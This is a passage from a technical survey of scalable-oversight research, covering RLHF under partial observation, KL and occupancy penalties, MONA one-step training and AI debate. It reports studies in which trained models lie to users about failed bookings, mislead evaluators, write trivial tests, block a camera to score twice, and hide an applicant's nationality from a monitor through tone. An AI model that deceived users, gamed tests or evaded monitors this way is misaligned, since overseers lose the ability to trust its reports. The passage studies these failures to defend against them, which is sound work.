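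Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the returns that the human's comparisons cannot rule out. A change is in this set if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the human's beliefs, whatever she observes. If the only such change is zero, her comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, and the original guarantee holds again.

The requirement that a reward function could produce the change removes all ambiguity in the NumPy task. An agent that stops early and one that succeeds silently leave the same log, but returns are sums of rewards for individual states, so comparisons of the other logs fix the value of stopping. The value of a silent success then follows from the average of the two. In the CUDA task, ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was suppressing errors.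 Comparisons reveal only the average value of these two cases, so a reward function that greatly favours suppression still fits the comparisons.

In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with the correct model of the user's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in one of those three, a CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still learned to suppress errors. They also prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns if there is no ambiguity. When ambiguity remains, a reward function that fits the feedback can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the human's partial view would.

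Nobody could write down a person's probability for every possible run of a coding agent. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. The human's rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she likes it.

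In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code. One contains a vulnerability that she misses, and the others have none. Her ratings therefore carry no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favors creating them fits the data perfectly. Adding a fifth block, valid code with a vulnerability that she does notice, solves the problem. Suppose she gives this block −3 and the block with the missed vulnerability 1, believing it to be merely valid. The difference, −4, is the value she places on a vulnerability, so the block she misjudged should also have scored −3.

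The general condition is that every combination of features that can really occur can be reconstructed by adding and subtracting the combinations the human perceives. She may misjudge some outputs, as long as she understands enough others. But the developer has to know which features matter, which are truly present in each output, and which she noticed. If no one can detect a vulnerability, the developer can't know which outputs contain it, so the original problem remains.

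Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model, accepting a broader one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Broadening the model makes the first condition easier to meet but can make the second harder, because a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

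People's beliefs may also be unstable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences between its actions. That study concerns beliefs about what the agent will be able to do, whereas Lang and colleagues model beliefs about what it has done. A developer would have to model both correctly.

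The lesson that enough comparisons reveal what people want therefore needs a qualification. With partial observation, it holds if the developer knows the human's beliefs well and those beliefs leave no ambiguity about what the human wants. Standard RLHF doesn't model those beliefs.

### Experiments on misled evaluators

The best-known test with real people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks whose correct answers they could check. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before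 or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitates how the students checked code.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
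|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on actual correctness, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

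In the theorem's terms, higher approval is a higher J_obs and more approval of wrong outputs is a larger overestimate, so the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to the models they started from. Other parts of the setup match the theorem only loosely. The evaluators could see the whole passage or program, rather than only part of it, but lacked the time to check it. The training rewards were proxies for the evaluators' judgement. The theorem also compares a fully optimised policy with the best possible one, which was not available here.

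A more serious problem is that the training may have been faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they say they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong outputs, but it is now doubtful that normal RLHF would have produced the models that misled them.

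Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, come closer to the theorem's mechanism, but with language models simulating the users instead of real people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one environment, the user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool, which the user can't see, returns an error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to act as though it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip.

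This is almost exactly the hiding agent. The person giving feedback can't see part of the state, and an honest report lowers the rating while a false one raises it. The main difference is that a language model produced the simulated user's belief, so nobody could check whether the ratings followed from that belief as the formula requires. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

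Another of their results is more alarming but further from the theorem. In conversations resembling therapy, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2 percent of users were of this kind, it learned to identify them and treated the rest properly. These users could read everything the assistant wrote, and they approved of bad advice because of their own weaknesses. Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people for their simulated results, so the failed replication slightly weakens their case too. Carroll worked on both the original simulations and the critique.

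Later studies add evidence but don't include the missing test. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A rise in both approval and misleading language is consistent with deceptive inflation, but counting types of language doesn't establish what the evaluators came to believe.

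*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The experimenters led some copies of a model to believe that the grader rewards honesty and others to believe that it rewards finishing the task, then measured how often each broke an explicit promise. A version from early in reinforcement learning broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A version from late in training broke it only 9 percent of the time in the honesty condition, and the gap between the two conditions was much larger. The rate of faking a log followed the same pattern. The theorem concerns only which policy scores best, so it can apply to an agent that has no beliefs about its grader. But if later training makes honesty depend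 more on what the grader rewards, a grader with a restricted view becomes a bigger risk.

Some researchers have tried to show the evaluator more instead of modelling her beliefs. *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback after the evaluator has seen simulated consequences of following the AI's advice, and proves that this generally reduces misalignment. In the booking example, a user who rates the assistant after arriving at the airport would know there was no ticket. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's entire record and report deception, with a verifier to check its reports. This reduced several kinds of deception in small language models, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method requires a complete record of what the agent did and a verifier that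 usually judges it correctly.

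## Limits on optimisation, from single decisions to sequences

Showing evaluators more information, or modelling what they believe, can make a learned reward more accurate, but some error will remain. Two well-known proposals aim to stop an AI from exploiting that error. One penalises the AI for moving away from a policy that people already trust, and its best guarantees are for single decisions. The other is meant to turn a long task into a series of single decisions by training the AI on one step at a time, so that it gains nothing from a scheme spread over several steps.

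### Measuring distance from a trusted policy

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained policy gives response x with probability P(x) and the trusted policy gives it with probability Q(x), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum is over all responses, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the trusted policy flatters the user 10 percent of the time. A policy that flatters the user 20 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.04 nats from the trusted policy, and one that flatters the user 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 1.76 nats.

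In RLHF, developers usually train the model to maximise the average proxy reward minus β times its divergence from the model they started with. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β therefore lets the reward change the policy a lot.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The model writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the original model is at most

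log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. To derive the formula, rank all possible responses by proxy reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The rank u of a single response is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice.

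### Why a small divergence helps in a single decision

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. When training raises the average proxy reward, the average true value rises by that amount minus the rise in the average error. So a limit on how much the average error can rise also limits the damage from optimising the proxy.

If the error always lies within a range of width w, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in its average to w√(D/2). With w = 1 and a divergence D of 0.02, the limit is 0.1, so a policy that raised the proxy reward by 0.3 must have raised the true value by at least 0.2.

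Errors without a fixed range are still manageable if they are light-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer at least exponentially fast. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error can rise by at most σ√(2D). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any light-tailed distribution, a limited divergence allows only a limited rise, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

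With heavy-tailed errors, there is no such limit. Suppose that under the trusted policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The table shows two new policies that make very large errors slightly more common and otherwise leave the distribution unchanged.

| Errors made more common | Chance under trusted policy | Chance under new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
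|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

The second policy is far closer to the trusted one but exploits the reward just as much. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same two divergences would allow rises of only 0.41 and 0.017. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and achieving essentially no more true value. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

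The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for texts with extremely high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain. But they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future rewards may come from sources such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the problem in theory, but it would also remove a trading agent's incentive to avoid the largest losses.

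### The rise and fall of the true reward

Hard optimisation can be unsafe even when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the light-tailed error is also independent of the true value and the true value has no upper bound. Independence often fails in practice. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting harder for a high score brings the average true value back to mediocre.

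Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a decline of this sort. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could measure the true reward cheaply. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

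- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The first formula puts the peak gold reward at d = α/(2β) and the return to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The second formula puts the return at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

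They also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same KL limit can be strict for one method and loose for the other. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold reward available at a given divergence, although they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. A designer therefore still has to know where to stop, which requires some access to the true reward.

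The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

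*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models on whole conversations with simulated users. Much as with single replies, scores on a separate evaluation rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The models learned some of the same tricks in both cases, such as stacking several questions together. Adding new penalties for such patterns during training kept the evaluation scores high.

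For single responses, then, the lesson that staying close to a trusted policy limits the damage holds if the errors are bounded or light-tailed.

### How small deviations add up

An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of decisions. If it has a 1 percent chance of departing from the trusted policy's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. Many departures are harmless, and the agent can often undo them, but the danger comes from those that change every later state.

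Suppose that at each step an agent can make an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The trusted policy does this with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, and the trained policy with a probability of 1 in 100. After the mistake, the two behave identically. Over a 500-step run, the average divergence between their choices is only 0.007 nats per step. But the trained agent spends about 80 percent of the run in the damaged state, compared with 2.5 percent for the trusted one. The divergence between how the two policies split their time between the damaged and undamaged states is about 2.5 nats.

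The designer could limit the total divergence over the whole run, since the divergence between two policies' trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. But a total of 0.02, which kept the average error within 0.1 in the earlier example, leaves only 0.00004 for each of 500 steps, so the agent could hardly learn anything new.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose comparing policies by the states they reach as well as the actions they choose. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of its time, discounted by γ, that it spends taking action a in state s. The policy's average reward under this measure equals its return multiplied by 1 − γ.

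Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a designer wants self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute and rewards them for average traffic speed. In normal driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp, which speeds up the traffic already on the motorway and leaves the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

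The main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, the average of μ/μ_base − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. It penalises visits to states and actions that are rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does.

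With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new occupancy measure can change the remainder's average by at most √χ² times the remainder's standard deviation. The proxy gain is therefore at most rG + √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

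Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy gains 0.4 on the proxy. If χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If χ² is 1, the theorem guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.25. The new policy must also never do anything that the base policy never does, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give such a guarantee.

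They tested the penalties in five environments, using a second neural network to estimate the occupancy divergence. Besides the traffic problem, they used:

- a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions
- a diabetes simulator whose proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health
- a small grid in which a robot gets credit for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant looks watered
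- a chatbot trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
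| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it prevented reward hacking but achieved only 11 percent of the corresponding improvement.

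These results make every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the table shows the best of several penalty strengths as judged by the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy can't measure. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. Occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess may be enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops the same framework further.

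The chatbot column has no separate occupancy result because the two kinds of penalty are the same when a chatbot is trained on single replies. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. The success of KL penalties in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the penalties will restrain agents whose actions change what happens next. With such agents, the overseer has to limit how far both their choices and their situations drift.

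### Training on one step at a time

The second proposal removes the incentive to exploit the reward's errors over several steps, without correcting the errors themselves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired, high-return strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, which it must run against those tests. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.10 and the program then earns 0.60, while trivial tests earn 0.09 and the program then earns 1.00. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so the agent learns to write trivial tests, for a total of 1.09 instead of 0.70. If training scores each step only by its own reward, the agent learns to write thorough tests, because 0.10 is more than 0.09.

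A completely short-sighted agent would be of little use on long tasks, so MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) adds a second reward at each step. An overseer sets this reward by estimating how much the proposed action will help later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control an event if a path of causes runs from its action through that event to something it is rewarded for. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state, whereas in MONA they stop at the current step. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about that step. The coding agent could also still use a hack that needs only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test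 inputs and prints the expected answers.

### When the incentive returns

An algorithm designed to be short-sighted can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on the current reward should always defect.

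Simple one-step learners almost always defected. But many learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had put them in a better position.

Even without any selection between learners, one-step Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its last move mostly sees the payoffs for cooperating twice (0) and defecting twice (−0.5). It seldom sees the mixed cases that would show the advantage of defecting, so cooperating can look just as good.

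Rotating the learners among copies of the environment largely solved the problem in these small tests, because a different learner then benefited from each investment. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and drove some kinds of reader away.

If a developer trains several one-step agents and keeps the one with the best long-term results, that choice is itself optimisation over many steps, and it could bring back the behaviour that one-step training was meant to prevent.

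### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests and then code. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. The experimenters had to prompt Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show much improvement.

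In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, this agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

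In one run, the experimenters mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. The monitor's penalty therefore probably did not teach it to do so. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. An agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. As the experimenters lengthened the planning horizon, agents began to block the camera.

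### What one-step training gives up

In theory, MONA need not reduce an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the true long-term value of each action under the best policy, the resulting agent is optimal. If approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA performs worse when the overseer doesn't recognise a good plan. They give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake, so they would not have approved it in advance. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

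Recent results suggest that limiting optimisation to single steps could substantially reduce performance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents on the total reward for a multi-step coding task. The total rose by 0.331, while the average quality score of individual steps fell by 0.097. An agent trained only on those step scores would have had no reason to accept worse steps for a higher total. The figures don't show whether the worse steps were worth accepting or were ways of exploiting the reward, and an overseer would face the same uncertainty.

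The overseer might try to limit this drawback by checking what an action leads to before approving it. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in a way that the fixed copy picked up, and the hacking returned. So one-step training removes multi-step hacks only if the overseer bases approval on its own judgement of the plan rather than on the plan's results.

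Even then, MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks, so a one-step agent can still stumble into one whose first step happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues' fourth experiment, on auctions, was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude, but the bidders tried it and then went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

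*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) partly replicated the original MONA experiment. Using the original published data, Heath confirmed that agents hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. This checks the original analysis but is not a new test of the neural-network result. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned from examples, which a real overseer would probably have to use. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath ran most of these settings only once, with at most 3,072 training steps instead of about a million. An agent this incapable has little opportunity to hack the reward, so longer training could make it more useful or less safe.

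## Debate between AIs, from optimal play to real debaters

An overseer may fail to recognise a good plan, as with Move 37, but anyone who knows the rules of Go can count the score at the end of a game. If two strong programs disagree about a move, a novice can let them play on and see who wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs in a similar way, through a zero-sum game. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

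### What optimal debaters can show a weak judge

Suppose the question is how many of the 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023 are prime. The answer is 172, but one AI, Alice, says 173. The judge can add and can test a single number, but doesn't have time to test them all. So Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and she answers 97 and 76. These add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to the 76. Alice has to split that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a wrong count. After ten halvings one number is left, say 1,001, and Alice has to claim it is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 172, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

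The judge checks ten sums and one number. Doubling the range adds one step, so a range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers takes 300 steps.

Irving and colleagues proved the general theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate always gives the right answer. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

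The proof adds one turn at a time. A judge without help can answer questions in the class P, which are solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may offer evidence x, the judge can also answer questions of the form "is there an x that passes my check?", which make up the class NP. If Bob may reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x that passes my check for every y?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard result, every PSPACE question can be written as such a chain with polynomially many turns, and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

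Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because the theorem relies on many assumptions that don't hold in a real debate, including that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In a range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, Alice would need to know the true counts, and Bob would need to know which half she got wrong.

The judge also never errs. Because the debaters choose which branch to follow, a single error can be enough to spoil the result. If the judge wrongly believed that the prime 1,009 was composite, a dishonest Bob could steer the debate to 1,009 and beat an honest Alice, even if the judge was right about the other 1,023 numbers.

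Finally, the theorem assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which an AI practises against itself, would come close, as it had in Go. They also hoped that at equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth.

### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the protocol with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020). They fixed several faults in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and could not fix it.

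Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with another example about primes. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the possible divisors, up to the square root of x, into 1,024 ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. Bob knows that she is wrong about exactly one range, but he doesn't know which. If he repeatedly halves the set of ranges, guessing each time which half contains the divisor, he reaches the right range after ten steps in only one of 1,024 debates on average, and even that range contains far too many numbers to check.

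Here the lie is easy to tell, and Bob finds it almost impossible to refute even though he knows it is a lie. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and could therefore factor x.

One way to avoid this problem is to stop splitting claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge, and Bob can recheck the steps and point to any false one. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For a contract drafted by an AI, a rater might read only a few sentences. The paper also extends its results to human judgements that vary at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols that use a single AI with no opponent.

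But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument may be too long for the AI to produce if a human has to judge it, even when a version that another AI could judge is short. A coding agent, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

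Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, goes back to splitting claims but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest off, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim next. In the last round, the human judge rules on what remains. Alice gains the gap between Bob's estimate and the truth if she got the direction right, and loses it if she got it wrong. In earlier rounds, Bob's newer estimates stand in for the truth, so he risks a loss if they are inconsistent with his previous ones.

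Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each step a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole argument a 0 percent chance. If Alice picks a step at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she doesn't benefit from hiding the error.

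Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d rounds of splitting. Both depend on a number ρ that measures how delicate an argument the protocol will accept.

- Completeness: if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any policy of Alice's, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

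Alice therefore does best by being right. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. The case for software with many overlapping tests is similarly stable, because doubt about any one test doesn't overturn it.

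The condition excludes arguments in which every step is essential, such as most mathematical proofs. Suppose all ten steps of Alice's argument are true, and a dishonest Bob again gives each step a probability of 90 percent and the conclusion a probability of zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on any one step, so Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging him. If each step has ten essential parts of its own, he can spread the error further, and she gains only 0.01. An honest Alice can therefore lose with a correct argument that depends on every step. This failure errs on the side of caution, because soundness doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and debating the rest.

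A designer could admit every ten-part argument by setting ρ to 10, since ρ never needs to exceed the number of parts. But the protocol would then have no advantage over Bob guessing. With three rounds, a difference between honesty and lying would show up in training only after about 10³ = 1,000 debates either way, compared with about 4³ = 64 if ρ were 4.

An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined as authors.

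The soundness guarantee is also less practical than it sounds. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. A Bob that needs less computation may exist, but the proof doesn't provide one. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a hard problem. The theorem therefore shows that a good enough opponent exists, but not whether training would find him.

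### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to unlimited debaters and analyzes how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. In its main construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for a million.

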